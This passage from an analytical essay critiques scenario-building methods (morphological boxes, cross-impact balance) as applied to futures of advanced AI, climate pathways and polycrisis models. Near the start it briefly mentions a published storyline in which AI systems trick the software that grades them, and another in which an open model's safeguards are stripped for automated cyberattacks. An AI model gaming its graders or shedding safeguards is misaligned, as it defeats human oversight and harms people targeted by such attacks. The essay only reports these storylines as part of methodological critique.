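Another problem with the third exclusion is that the code does the opposite of what the explanation describes. The explanation drops open-weight models *without* misuse, but the code drops those with insufficient guardrails, where misuse would be expected. The published scenarios follow the explanation. In the ending called Decentralised mayhem, a research collective breaks the safeguards on an open model, and hackers use the uncensored versions for a wave of automated attacks.

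Correcting the code would still leave 210 scenarios, but 70 of them would be different. Even then the fit would be imperfect, because the Centre for Future Generations defines the guardrails driver in terms of closed models and biological design tools. As defined, none of the nine drivers covers whether people misuse open models.

The second exclusion depends on what "narrow American lead" means, and CFG defines it in two opposite ways. In its list of drivers, CFG says the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. The exclusion then follows almost by logic, since an American company that leads everyone by a year must lead China by a year too, but it would still wrongly remove a world with a Chinese front-runner. In explaining the exclusion, however, CFG says the United States is at least a year ahead. That is compatible with an American front-runner,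 so there would be nothing to exclude.

The first exclusion also has an odd effect. CFG reasoned that alignment matters less if AI never automates research, so it removed the scenarios without automated research in which alignment remains unsolved. As a result, alignment is coded as solved in every remaining scenario without automated research. Yet in the published Plateau storyline, AI systems learn to trick the software that grades them, which hardly suggests that alignment is solved. Merging the two alignment states wherever the difference doesn't matter would have been clearer and kept the count at 210.

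A stricter team might also have questioned some of the combinations that passed. In 84 of the 210 scenarios, AI makes AI research three times as fast but can't reliably do routine office tasks. Specialised research systems might make that possible, though it seems far-fetched. In 48 scenarios, the United States and China are in an arms race while both belong to a binding agreement that restricts AI development. Excluding both combinations would leave 102 scenarios, fewer than half.

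None of these slips would be visible if CFG had published only its storylines. Ritchey expects a first round of pair judgements to expose errors of this kind, and a second round could have fixed most of these.

### From 210 scenarios to ten endings

Officials won't read 210 scenarios, so CFG had to reduce them further. It grouped similar ones around a few situations it considered essential, such as growing rivalry between the United States and China. Within each group, the team discussed whether changing another driver would matter for decisions, and didn't create a separate scenario if it wouldn't. CFG ended up with about ten groups, as it had expected.

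CFG then revised its scenarios in response to twenty outside experts and the news. It had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but experts suggested that rival powers might instead settle into a long standoff, so the Arms Race scenario now has one ending for each. Neither war nor standoff is a state of any of the nine drivers, so the difference between these endings came from outside the morphological box. After Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released competitive open models, CFG also gave its Takeoff scenario an ending with more widely distributed development.

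CFG added numbers to the scenarios as the last step. For example, training compute at first grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau and 3.5 a year in Takeoff, then grows more slowly. These rates make the scenarios easier to compare, but CFG chose them to match the storylines, so they can't be used to test whether any scenario is plausible.

### Job loss and public backlash

CFG's earlier cut from 25 drivers to nine probably shaped the results more than any exclusion. CFG wanted drivers that were as causally independent of one another as possible, so it set aside "upstream" drivers, which matter mainly because they influence others, and "downstream" drivers, which mostly follow from others.

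Job loss was excluded as a downstream factor, on the grounds that it depends largely on how autonomous AI becomes. Public backlash was excluded as an upstream factor because its main effect is to make a halt to AI scaling or an international agreement more likely. The nine remaining factors are about technology, competition between developers, and relations between governments.

That is reasonable for a study of how advanced AI might develop, but it removes a possible feedback loop. CFG says that more autonomous AI causes job loss and that a backlash makes an agreement more likely, but it doesn't connect job loss to the backlash. GO-Science's Transformation Economy does, with mass protests and populist campaigns against AI as unemployment rises. An agreement would then restrict AI development, completing the loop.

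CIB could represent this loop with four drivers. Capability promotes job loss, job loss promotes backlash, backlash promotes an agreement, and an agreement hinders capability. If nothing else influenced these drivers, no scenario would be consistent. The drivers would keep cycling between fast progress with growing resistance and slow progress with fading resistance, much as oversight and accidents cycle in the earlier example.

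The criterion is also hard to reconcile with Johansen's advice that drivers should have many connections. If CFG's nine drivers were causally independent, only contradictions in their definitions could rule out a combination. But CFG relies on a causal link to exclude an arms race without automated research.

Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024) suggest a different remedy in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*. They use the history of atomic technology to argue that a technology's effects depend heavily on when and where it emerges, and propose building separate scenarios for how AI develops and for the society it arrives in. A team could pair each AI scenario with each society scenario and screen the combinations. Society would then no longer be treated as a result of AI in every scenario, but the scenarios would still leave out how AI changes society over time unless the team also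 scored influences between the two.

### Fifteen million combinations and four clusters

Kilian and colleagues used 14 drivers, including race dynamics, corporate governance and the region where advanced AI first appears. The text gives a total of 47 states for these drivers, but the results table lists 46. The count of 15,116,544 scenarios also implies 46, with ten drivers having three states each and four having four.

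Kilian and colleagues surveyed researchers, risk analysts and members of online AI safety forums because they thought expertise on AI was too scattered to rely on the usual small group. Respondents rated how likely each state was and how much impact it would have. They received 79 responses on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many people found harder to judge.

The survey predates ChatGPT, so its ratings are now mainly of historical interest. A fast takeoff, in which AI goes from human level to superintelligence within days or less, had the highest impact rating (0.88), followed by an AI arms race (0.86). Development in the United States or Europe had the highest likelihood rating (0.78). The likelihood ratings aren't probabilities, because those for the three mutually exclusive timelines for advanced AI add up to 1.51.

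The study's combined ratings are flawed because nobody judged whether the paired states could exist together. Respondents rated each state separately, and the researchers told them to ignore how states depend on one another. The researchers then averaged the two states' ratings to score each pair.

Averaging likelihoods can't replace that judgement, as two pairs from the study show. Low capability, which means that AI improves only marginally on the systems of 2022, has a likelihood of 0.27. Pairing it with a slow transition (0.33), which fits it naturally, gives an average of 0.30. Pairing it with a fast takeoff (0.45) gives 0.36. By this measure, a future in which AI barely improves yet becomes superintelligent within days is more likely than one in which it barely improves and changes slowly.

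The averages also break the first section's rule about conjunctions, because the average of two unequal numbers is always higher than the lower number.

Kilian and colleagues list a cross-consistency assessment among their steps, but their only example of an inconsistent pair is a state paired with itself. They kept 1,120 pairs, although 46 states allow only 981 pairs between different drivers. Including a further driver from the appendix, which has three routes to superintelligence, would raise that to 1,119. The assessment therefore seems to have removed almost no pairs of states from different drivers, and to have kept even low capability with a fast takeoff.

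The researchers then grouped the pairs by average impact and likelihood using k-means, an algorithm that divides data into a chosen number of groups of similar items. However, states with similar scores don't necessarily belong together. For example, a timeline of more than 40 years and safety techniques that scale to advanced AI had almost identical ratings, but neither implies the other.

The four groups became four scenarios, broadly ordered from low to high impact:

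- **Balancing Act:** countries turn inward, and AI remains weak for more than 40 years.
- **Accelerating Change:** AI companies gain power over governments, and technology changes faster than institutions can manage.
- **Shadow Intelligent Networks:** advanced capabilities arise from many AI systems interacting across networks.
- **Emergence:** a secretive programme outside the West produces a sudden takeoff during an arms race.

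These futures are recognisable, and some are coherent. The ordering by score probably helps, because high-impact states, such as an arms race and a fast takeoff, often fit together. But the study has no way to identify the cases where they don't. Accelerating Change combines fairly good safety standards and governance with hostile geopolitics. Kilian and colleagues call some of its combinations less intuitive and welcome them as unusual. They may be right, but an analyst using morphological analysis would check at this point whether the states can coexist.

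The researchers also analysed correlations between the ratings and found two groups of states, one with slower or more widely distributed progress and the other with fast and centralised progress. This comes closer to testing which states belong together, though it shows only which ratings rose and fell together. The final set has four scenarios because the researchers set the number of clusters.

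The study is therefore better evidence of what worried AI experts in 2022 than of which futures are coherent. It did not include judgments of the 981 pairs, though a group could have made them in a little over eight hours at 30 seconds per pair.

### How much the screening decided

The screening did roughly half of the narrowing in Britain's 2023 set, less in CFG's and very little in that of Kilian and colleagues.

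| Study | Full space | After screening | Published | What decided the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, 2023 | 32 | 13 | 5 | expert vote |
| GO-Science, 2026 | 64 possible | none reported | 5 | rewriting, with one scenario added for balance |
| Centre for Future Generations | 512 | 210 | 10 endings | grouping, expert advice and events |
| Kilian and colleagues | 15,116,544 | almost no pairs removed | 4 | clustering by score |

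GO-Science and CFG both kept 41% of their scenarios after screening, far more than the 1% to 10% that Ritchey finds typical. A vote then reduced GO-Science's 13 remaining scenarios to five. There were 1,287 possible sets of five, all of which would have passed the same consistency test. CFG's ten endings each represent an average of 21 scenarios.

Someone has to choose among the consistent scenarios, and experts who know what officials need are better placed to do it than a computer. Grouping scenarios also loses less information than deleting them, as long as readers can tell which scenarios each ending represents. The risk is that readers will think a missing future was screened out as impossible when it was left out for relevance or balance.

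A team could reduce that risk by requiring every state that passes the screening to appear in at least one published scenario. If any cooperative scenario was on Britain's shortlist of 13, this rule would have put one in the 2023 set. A stricter version would require every pair of states that passes the screening to appear, which takes at least six scenarios when there are five two-state drivers and no exclusions. Experts could still vote, but only between sets that meet the rule.

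### A CIB study of AI in universities

CIB studies of AI are much harder to find. Researchers have begun to use language models in place of experts in CIB, as in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, but that paper is about energy. Thompson (2026) uses CIB to study what would lead universities to adopt AI in *A methodology for consistent scenario construction*, a doctoral thesis at Durban University of Technology.

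Thompson wanted to avoid the long workshops that CIB usually requires. She collected 27 factors from published research on technology adoption and identified the most critical factors by the strength of the relationships in those studies. She then recruited experts through the social network X to score the influences between factors online, and used CIB to turn their scores into scenarios.

The result is four scenarios. In the best case, university staff see the value of AI, know what it can do and feel that their institution supports them. In the worst case, all three are low. The other two are mixed. In one, the infrastructure exists, but staff know little about AI and see little value in it. In the other, staff know about AI but don't find it useful, and their colleagues don't push them to adopt it.

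The two extremes would have been easy to predict because most factors in theories of technology adoption reinforce one another. For example, awareness raises perceived value, and support makes a system seem easier to use. If every high state promotes the other high states and every low state promotes the other low ones, "everything high" and "everything low" are consistent whatever the exact scores. Thompson thinks the best case may be too optimistic for many institutions and the worst case is unrealistically extreme.

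The mixed scenarios are more informative because they show where adoption could stall. In the second one, a university would waste money on an awareness campaign, since its staff already know about AI and want a reason to use it. Thompson doesn't write full storylines for any of the four scenarios, and acknowledges that people recruited online vary in expertise.

In her matrix, AI is something that universities may or may not adopt. The effects of adoption, such as changes in how many people universities employ or why students attend, don't feed back into the scenarios.

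## What have they found about whole societies?

Studies of whole societies can include the effects that Thompson's matrix leaves out, because they treat technology, the economy and politics as drivers that act on one another. Climate researchers needed such studies early because projecting emissions to 2100 requires assumptions about population, wealth and government. Their work also offers the best chance to compare CIB with storylines that other experts had already written.

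### A gap in the emissions scenarios

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In 2000 it published the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES), which is based on four storylines about how the world might develop. Six modelling teams turned these into 40 quantitative scenarios. The IPCC called all 40 "equally valid" and gave them no probabilities.

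Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, used CIB to test the internal consistency of the IPCC's four official storylines. They ranked a very large number of combinations by consistency and found that the storylines varied widely on this measure. They also found that the IPCC set under-represented futures with highly carbon-intensive development.

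The analysis began as part of a doctoral dissertation, which Schweizer's *2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* describes in more detail. Some SRES scenarios contain trends that reinforce one another and could last for decades, while others look like a passing stage between two situations. The carbon-intensive futures were perfectly consistent and remained so when Schweizer changed the judgements. Their emissions might exceed anything in the SRES. Schweizer attributes such gaps to people imagining futures too close to the trends of their own time.

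The consistency of low-carbon futures depended more on the influence scores. One group of SRES scenarios, in which the world runs mostly on non-fossil energy, became much more consistent when Schweizer gave global environmental policy a stronger influence. A poor consistency score can therefore reflect an assumption about politics, and Schweizer recommended making energy and emissions policy explicit drivers.

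Schweizer also writes that the study anticipated observations that global emissions were tracking the highest rates the IPCC had considered. This is weak evidence for a method that has little other evidence behind it. The observations date from 2006 to 2008, and Schweizer finished the dissertation in 2010, so whoever scored the matrix could have known about them. A few years of emissions are also a weak test of a trend projected to last a century.

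Besides intuitive storyline writing, the IPCC's approval process may have contributed to the gap. Before the final plenary, where governments approve a report, the draft had two fossil-heavy scenarios in one storyline, one based on coal and the other on oil and gas. The plenary merged them into the single fossil-intensive scenario in the published set. A CIB matrix would not have prevented this, but it would have left a record of both scenarios.

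In *Telling better stories*, a response to Schweizer and Kriegler, Kemp-Benedict (2012) concluded that CIB should be a useful tool for building the next round of climate scenarios.

### Thirteen drivers for the next round

The next round was the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five accounts of how societies might develop. *The Roads Ahead* (2015) explains that researchers can combine these accounts with climate projections and assumptions about climate policy. The SSP framework sorts futures by how hard it would be for a society to cut its emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to a changed climate. In three of the five pathways, the two difficulties are the same, either low, medium or high. In the other two, one is high and the other is low.

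While the SSPs were still taking shape, researchers used CIB to work out what each type might look like. They asked 74 experts which social factors mattered most, and 25 replied in time. The replies produced 13 drivers, including population, income per person, extreme poverty, quality of governance and carbon intensity. Giving each driver a low, medium and high trend produces 3¹³ = 1,594,323 possible scenarios and requires 1,404 judgements. The researchers divided the judgements among experts in different fields over 19 sessions. Those who attended a workshop each gave 108 scores in an hour or less, so a matrix of this size is manageable.

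The researchers then sorted the 1,000 most consistent scenarios into the five types. Every type had some, but 850 fell into the three types in which both difficulties move together, and the other 150 fell into the two mixed types. In the mixed type where cutting emissions is hard and adapting is easy, the researchers found no particular logic behind the high population and good governance. These scenarios were mostly there because they didn't fit any other type.

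The opposite mixed type made more sense. In it, an inventive but badly governed world develops clean energy, while poverty and education improve only modestly. The researchers hadn't expected this, because earlier work on the SSPs suggested that innovation would also help people adapt. However, they had divided the experts' scores into two panels to see how much the results depended on who gave them. The second panel's scores led to a different finding about innovation, but both panels' scores linked poor governance to difficulty in adapting.

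The consistency test was looser than the usual CIB rule. In some of the 1,000 scenarios, a driver's state scored as many as 9 points below the best alternative. The split between 850 and 150 also depends on how the researchers combined 13 drivers into two measures of difficulty. When they gave some drivers extra weight, more scenarios fell into the mixed types.

This is weaker evidence than the SRES study that enumeration finds missing futures. The five types came first and every scenario had to go into one of them, so the researchers learned which types were easy to fill but could not have discovered a sixth.

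### What such a comparison can show

Nobody can yet check these scenarios against the year 2100, but a comparison can show where the futures people chose to write about don't match what experts believe about causes. If the experts' scores imply that a carbon-heavy world would sustain itself, and hardly any storyline describes one, then the set underrepresents a future that fits the experts' own judgments, although that future may be unlikely.

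Different people often write the storylines and score the matrix, so differences between the two may come from their opinions rather than the methods. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign half of a group of experts to write storylines and the other half to fill in a matrix, then compare the results. Researchers could also have experts score a matrix for a past period, such as 1990 to 2020, and compare the results with what happened, although the experts would find it hard to forget how things turned out.

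Lloyd and Schweizer (2014), in *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research*, defend CIB without relying on successful forecasts. Climate models take emissions from socioeconomic scenarios as an input, so projected temperatures depend partly on how someone chose those scenarios, a process that Lloyd and Schweizer consider very subjective. They distinguish seven meanings of "objective" and argue that CIB is more objective than the traditional approach. They conclude that scenario methods should satisfy all seven, because climate assessments help people respond to a climate that exists independently of them.

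The paper also discusses critics who doubt that all seven meanings suit scenario work. These critics could prefer alternatives other than storytelling judged by intuition. A society's future, unlike perhaps the climate, depends on people's opinions, since people can read a scenario and act to prevent it. CIB is also only partly objective. Anyone who runs the same matrix gets the same consistent scenarios, but another group of experts may produce a different matrix, as the two SSP panels did.

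Some researchers would pick a final set of scenarios that differ as much as possible from one another, instead of using consistency to choose it, so that planners see a wide range. That seems better for stress-testing a policy, while consistency is more useful for asking which situations might last.

### Eleven systems and four million worlds

The Cascade Institute in Canada has applied CIB to the entire world. Its Polycrisis Core Model is about "polycrisis", meaning crises in several global systems that make one another worse. In *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0*, Homer-Dixon (2026) explains the choice of CIB by comparing it with World3, a computer model from 1972. World3 uses differential equations, and models of that kind generally need measurable quantities, so they tend to neglect social processes. Much expert knowledge about politics or conflict is vaguer, such as medium confidence that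 one thing will lead to another, but CIB can still use it.

Version 2.5, from August 2025, has 11 drivers. Five are social (economy, type of government, world order, inequality and conflict) and six are material (energy, climate, health, food, transport and information technology). Together, the 11 drivers have 45 states, which gives 4,050,000 possible scenarios. The team made 1,832 judgements about how these states would affect one another in 2040, and 11 of the scenarios were consistent.

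Homer-Dixon and colleagues group nine of the 11 as "Illiberal Decline". All nine have low growth, high inequality within and between countries, and war or widespread violence. The tenth, "Mad Max", is a collapse in which governments, the economy and industrial food production fail. The last is the "Hope attractor", with strong democracy, little violence, low inequality and breakthroughs in clean energy and farming. Even in that future, the world warms by 2.5 to 4°C by 2100.

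| Outcome in v2.5 | Consistent scenarios | Starting scenarios that lead there | Share of all scenarios | Consistency value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illiberal Decline | 9 | 3,039,291 | 75% | 0 |
| Mad Max | 1 | 539,844 | 13% | 1 |
| Hope | 1 | 11,118 | 0.3% | 2 |
| None of the 11 | – | 459,747 | 11% | – |

The last row shows the roughly 460,000 scenarios left over after adding up the published weights. These presumably end in cycles, which global succession can create. They outnumber the scenarios that lead to Hope by 41 to 1, but the synopsis doesn't discuss them.

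Counting nine scenarios in Illiberal Decline also overstates its variety. Two of them differ only in warming, which is 2.5 to 4°C in one and above 4°C in the other. The scores for warming come entirely from the other ten drivers, which are the same in both scenarios, so the two warming levels must have tied scores. The other seven scenarios group in a similar way, into two pairs and a group of three, so the cluster consists of four situations with interchangeable details.

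These ties explain why all nine have a consistency value of 0. A one-point change to a single score could eliminate one scenario of a tied pair but not the other, so the cluster is less sensitive to small changes than the individual scenarios in it. Hope has the widest margin of the 11 scenarios. Correcting a single score by one point could not make it inconsistent, even if the team adjusted a second score to keep the total at zero.

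### Stable is not the same as probable

A summary from the Cascade Institute (2025) describes the stable outcomes as ones that "could persist and are thus probable". This reasoning works if the world has had time to reach one of them. But 2040 was only 15 years away when the team published v2.5, and energy systems or political institutions can take longer than that to change. If they do, the world in 2040 is more likely to be moving between stable outcomes than to be in one.

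Homer-Dixon's August 2026 presentation, *Pathways to the Hope Attractor*, places today's world among the unstable scenarios, heading for decline unless people intervene. If instability made a scenario improbable, the present would be improbable too. The team's scores describe influences in 2040, so today's world may still be stable under today's influences. But influences that change between now and 2040 can change again by 2060, so a stable outcome may not stay stable for long.

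The weights only count starting scenarios, so they can't be used as the missing probabilities. The August presentation mostly calls the attractors "plausible", which is easier to defend, but it still concludes that most of humanity's likely futures are bad. Counting attractors doesn't establish that either, because breaking the ties in v2.5 could reduce its bad futures from ten to five without making a good future more likely.

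### How far errors cancel

Homer-Dixon and colleagues believe that if the model is built carefully, its errors will be generally unbiased and so tend to cancel. The arithmetic partly supports this. Each state's impact score is the sum of ten judgements, one from each of the other drivers. If each judgement is typically wrong by 1 point in a random direction, the sum is typically wrong by √10, or about 3.2 points, rather than 10.

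But consistency depends on the difference between two such sums, which has a typical error of √20, or about 4.5 points. The smallest margin in each of the 11 consistent scenarios is 0, 1 or 2. Even if each judgement were off by only half a point, the difference would typically be off by 2.2. The synopsis gives only the smallest margin for each scenario, so many drivers may have much wider ones. Still, the cancelling of random errors is not enough to justify confidence in the exact list of 11.

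Errors in the same direction add up. If a team overestimates by half a point how much each bad condition promotes another, the error reaches 5 points over ten drivers. The team rated every state for wellbeing from 0 to 4 to draw its charts, and these ratings give some reason to check for this kind of error. In v3.0, Hope has the best-rated state for nine of the 11 drivers, and Mad Max has the worst-rated state for seven.

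Any matrix in which good conditions mostly promote other good conditions will tend to have a consistent scenario like Hope, whatever the exact scores, as with Thompson's best case for universities. The world may well work that way, since good government probably does help health and the economy, but people may also find it natural to assume that good things go together. Hope is as speculative as the nearly two thousand judgements it follows from, although Homer-Dixon calls it "neither speculative nor aspirational" because those judgements are grounded in science.

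Another problem is that a score of +3 in the Polycrisis Core Model means high confidence that one state promotes another, rather than a strong influence as in ordinary CIB. Two small effects that the team is confident about can therefore outweigh one enormous effect that it doubts. This scoring is a poor fit for advanced AI, whose effects could be very large but are still hard to predict.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that modellers' decisions are always somewhat arbitrary, that their own values inevitably affect their judgements, that their team can't represent every worldview, and that turning expert intuition into numbers can remove nuance. To address these limits, they promised a codebook and a written reason for every score, so that others could enter their own judgements and rerun the model. They also said they were testing the model for bias, but neither the synopsis nor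 the two presentations from 2026 report the results.

### Newer versions and a second matrix

The model has changed quickly:

| Version | Succession rule | Consistent scenarios | Largest single attractor | Collapse | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2.5, August 2025 | global | 11 | 1,009,056 | 539,844 | 11,118 |
| v3.0, April 2026 | allowed-local | 11 | 1,674,576 | 688,451 | 51,733 |
| August 2026 presentation | not stated | 10 | about 1.8 million | 677,000 | about 67,000 |

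The allowed-local rule restricts local succession to changes in a driver that the team considers possible. Warming, for example, can't go from below 2.5°C to above 4°C without passing through the level in between. The team must have revised its scores as well, because Hope consists of the same states in v2.5 and v3.0 but its total impact score rose from 81 to 85. The number of scenarios leading to Hope grew sixfold in a year, but how much of that growth came from the revised scores and how much from the new rule can't be determined from the published figures.

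The August presentation also describes something close to a sensitivity test. The team taught Anthropic's AI model Claude how the Polycrisis Core Model works and asked it to produce its own matrix, which took eight hours. Claude's scores matched the team's exactly in 40% of cells and came within one point in 86%. Five of the new matrix's six attractors were bad, and the sixth was nearly identical to Hope.

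So the general pattern stayed the same with a fresh set of scores, but the number of attractors changed. This test is weaker than a second opinion from independent experts, because Claude used the same drivers and states and had probably learned from much of the same literature. The presentation doesn't include the rate at which two matrices would agree by chance, which could be fairly high if many scores are close to zero.

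The team now uses the model to search for routes to Hope. In v3.0, one scenario that leads there is only four steps from the present world, two material and two social. The August presentation treats each of the roughly 67,000 scenarios that lead to Hope as a possible policy target for 2040. If the world reached one of them, self-reinforcing processes should then carry it to Hope.

That is a sensible way to ask which changes need to happen together, but the distances are easy to misread because any change from one state to another counts as one step, however difficult it is. Moving the world economy from low growth to guided growth, for example, is a single step. A target near the edge of Hope's basin might also lead to a different outcome under another succession rule, so the team would need to test it under several.

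### Where AI appears

The Polycrisis Core Model represents AI only through its information technology driver, whose states are limited, managed and unmanaged rollout. In v2.5, each state appears in at least one bad future. Managed rollout appears in the Hope scenario, but also in two scenarios with international war and high inequality, one of them under a strong autocracy. By the team's scores, managed rollout is therefore not enough to secure a good outcome. The August presentation names one of its attractors "High-tech Autocracy".

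The driver describes how the world introduces information technology, but not what the technology can do. A managed rollout could involve ordinary office software or AI that does most jobs better than people. No driver represents culture, one of the three systems in the gradual disempowerment hypothesis. The economy driver distinguishes kinds of growth and contraction but doesn't specify whether people or machines do the work.

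A society where AI runs the economy and people live on generous state payments could have guided growth, low inequality, good health and regular elections. The model might classify it as Hope even if voters no longer had much power over anything important. The team has changed its drivers before, since an earlier description from the Cascade Institute has ten instead of 11. Adding one driver for AI capability and another for culture, with three states each, would require 558 more judgements.

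## Can the judgements in the matrix be trusted?

Both methods calculate scenarios from opinions, and the calculation can't correct a wrong opinion. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques that AI developers could borrow from other industries, found theoretical arguments for the accuracy of cross-impact analysis but no empirical studies of it. It still recommends the technique before important decisions, such as releasing a new model.

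Without a direct test of accuracy, a reader has to look at how a team collected its scores, how it combined them, and how much the scenarios change when the scores do.

### Collecting the scores

Many teams collect judgements in workshops, where experts can agree on what a state means before they score it, but a senior or talkative participant can sway the rest. Interviewing experts separately avoids this, but they don't hear each other's arguments. Surveys, like the one by Kilian and colleagues, reach more people but allow no discussion.

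The Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, is a compromise. Experts answer separately and give their reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts may then revise their answers. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that three rounds typically take three to four months.

Published research can replace some of this work. For *Cross-Impact Analysis with Crowdsourcing for Constructing Consistent Scenarios*, Thompson, Olugbara and Singh (2026) collected 36 factors that affect renewable energy adoption from 81 articles, along with statistical estimates of how strongly the factors influence one another. They kept the highest estimate when articles disagreed about a link, so a single study could make a link look strong. They then used a further calculation to cut the list to seven factors, including cost, ease of use and social influence.

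They then posted a survey on the social network X. In two weeks, 31 people qualified as experts under criteria that ranged from five years' experience to membership of a committee in the field. Only 14 of them finished, which is unsurprising because seven factors with two states each require 168 judgements.

The 14 sets of answers produced two consistent scenarios, one with every factor high and one with every factor low. Thompson and colleagues wanted three, a number that earlier writers recommend, so they also accepted scenarios in which a state scored up to two points below the best alternative. This added a third, mixed scenario, in which people know about renewable energy but see little value in it and get little support.

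In her thesis, Thompson also ran the renewable energy study with a tolerance of three points and the study of AI in universities with four. Her scale runs from −2 ("strongly hinders") to +2 ("strongly promotes"), so a tolerance of four points covers the whole scale. Some tolerance is sensible when scores are rough, but it should depend on how wrong the scores might be. In the renewable energy article, the researchers chose it according to how many scenarios they wanted.

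### A matrix that nobody believes

Thompson and colleagues combined the 14 experts' answers by taking the median in each cell. The median limits the effect of one extreme answer, but it can hide a split between experts. If seven experts score an influence at +2 and seven at −2, the median is 0, so the matrix shows no influence even though all 14 experts believe there is one.

Combining experts' scores can also go wrong even when every cell looks reasonable. Suppose three experts score the four-driver matrix from earlier sections. Expert A thinks highly capable AI will create more paid work than it replaces. Expert B expects AI firms to avoid tax, so wages will remain the main source of state revenue. Expert C expects elections and courts to protect citizens even if AI firms fund the state. They agree on everything else.

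| | High capability, on income from work | AI-run capital, on revenue from wages | Revenue from AI firms, on strong influence | Citizens' influence when AI is highly capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | +2 | −2 | −1 | strong |
| Expert B | −2 | +2 | −1 | strong |
| Expert C | −2 | −2 | +1 | strong |
| Median | −2 | −2 | −1 | weak |
| Mean | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.33 | strong or weak |

All three experts expect citizens to stay influential, but taking the median of their matrices produces a future in which citizens lose their influence. Each expert doubts a different link in the chain from capable AI to weak citizens, so each link still has the support of two experts. The mean is slightly better because it also allows the outcome all three expect.

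A workshop that votes on one cell at a time can make the same mistake. A team can avoid it by keeping a separate matrix for each expert, running CIB on each one, and reporting which outcomes recur. Here, all three matrices would lead to strong influence, but by different routes. With twenty experts the results would be hard to read, so a team might group people with similar views. A team that merges its scores can at least show the experts the finished scenarios and ask whether these follow from their beliefs. All three experts in this example would object to the scenarios produced from the merged scores.

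### Shaking the scores

Even a single expert's scores are rough. Ross and colleagues point out that the scores only rank influences, yet CIB adds them as if the step from 1 to 2 were the same size as the step from 2 to 3. Two influences of +1 therefore exactly offset one of −2. If the expert thinks of a 2 as three times as strong as a 1, the total should be negative, but the software still calculates zero.

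Sensitivity testing shows how much such errors could matter. The software changes the scores at random, finds the consistent scenarios again, and repeats this thousands of times. It then calculates the share of runs in which each scenario is consistent.

The four-driver matrix is small enough to work this out exactly. In the first test below, each of its eight nonzero judgements is equally likely to be right, one point too high or one point too low. The second test adds errors of two points in either direction, with all five possibilities equally likely.

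| Scenario | Consistent with errors up to 1 point | Consistent with errors up to 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate capability, work, wages, strong | 100% | 96% |
| High capability, AI-run capital, AI firms, weak | 100% | 77% |
| High capability, work, wages, strong | 33% | 40% |
| Moderate capability, AI-run capital, AI firms, weak | 33% | 32% |
| High capability, AI-run capital, AI firms, strong | 30% | 30% |

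The original matrix produces only the first two scenarios. Both remain consistent under every combination of one-point errors, so a team could report them as a fairly firm consequence of its beliefs. The other three each appear in about a third of the runs, which is too often to leave them out of a report. The morphological box excluded the combination of AI-run capital and state revenue from wages. With larger errors, even that combination is consistent in 15% of runs when AI is highly capable and citizens are strong.

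These shares depend on the size of error that the team assumes, and they aren't probabilities that a future will happen. The test didn't change the matrix's many zeros, so it can't reveal a direct effect that the team overlooked, such as capable AI making it easier for a government to watch its citizens. It also can't reveal a bias that tilts many scores the same way, because the random errors are independent of one another.

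Ross and colleagues added random noise to the 15-driver energy matrix 10,000 times at each of ten noise levels. One of their estimates of the effort needed to move between two scenarios changed by less than 0.1% on average. But they held the scenarios fixed, so the result doesn't show how often each scenario would have stayed consistent.

### How far human experts differ

Disagreement between experts is one guide to how large an error to assume. On the climate matrix, two panels reached different findings about innovation. In a cybersecurity study that Lorenz and Fritz reanalysed, two panels of experts estimated the chance that someone would succeed in developing malware with the help of AI systems of varying ability. Their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, although both panels gave higher estimates for more capable AI.

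Individual experts also make plain mistakes. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett, Murray and colleagues asked experts how much AI would add to the risk of ransomware, starting from given baseline figures. One expert apparently overlooked a baseline and gave a number three times lower. Another gave identical answers for AI systems of very different ability. A cross-impact survey with hundreds of cells probably contains similar mistakes, and finding them requires reading the individual answers because a median hides them.

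### Five experts in one language model

*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* uses no human experts. Ross and Ross argue that human panels are slow, costly and often too narrow, and rarely document dissent. They had one language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play five experts on Germany's energy transition, covering policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the European and global context.

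The model wrote out debates among simulated experts about which drivers to include, what states they should have, and how each state affects the others. The experts were prompted to be critical and not to agree too quickly, but every debate had to end in one agreed answer with a reason. The debates produced 15 drivers, such as policy stringency, public acceptance and the role of hydrogen, with three states each. That gives 3¹⁵ = 14,348,907 possible scenarios and 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 scores.

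The model also gave each score a confidence code from 1 to 5, which determined how much the score varied in the simulations. The standard deviation was 0.2 points at the highest confidence and 1.5 at the lowest, and it grew by half between 2025 and 2050. The software simulated 10,000 pathways in five-year steps, drawing the scores from these ranges. It added two kinds of random shock, one that changed the scores themselves and one that changed the totals while the drivers were adjusting. The second kind partly carried over from one period to the next.

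As the simulations approached 2050, more pathways were consistent with net-zero emissions. A panel of ten simulated stakeholders, including industry, unions and environmental groups, then compared four pathways and picked one. Three simulated experts turned the chosen pathway into numbers that energy models can use, such as carbon prices. In that pathway, Germany reaches net zero with little hydrogen, and climate policy tightens only in 2045.

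Two parts of that story depend little on the 1,890 scores. The stakeholders were told to prefer pathways that reach net zero by 2050. The late tightening of policy was a random draw, because the simulated experts had made policy stringency one of the drivers that change by chance between periods. A reader of the finished storyline could easily mistake the date for a finding.

Ross and Ross define a scenario's robustness as the share of runs in which it stays consistent, but they don't report those shares. They also didn't compare the matrix with one from a human panel. They have shown that a model can fill in a large matrix and explain every cell. That is useful, but we don't yet know whether the scores are any good.

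The saved transcripts run to more than 250,000 words, far more than most workshops record, so anyone can look up the argument for a given score. Reading all of them at 250 words a minute would take about 17 hours. The written argument also may not reliably show why the model gave that score, since the model could probably have argued just as fluently for a different one.

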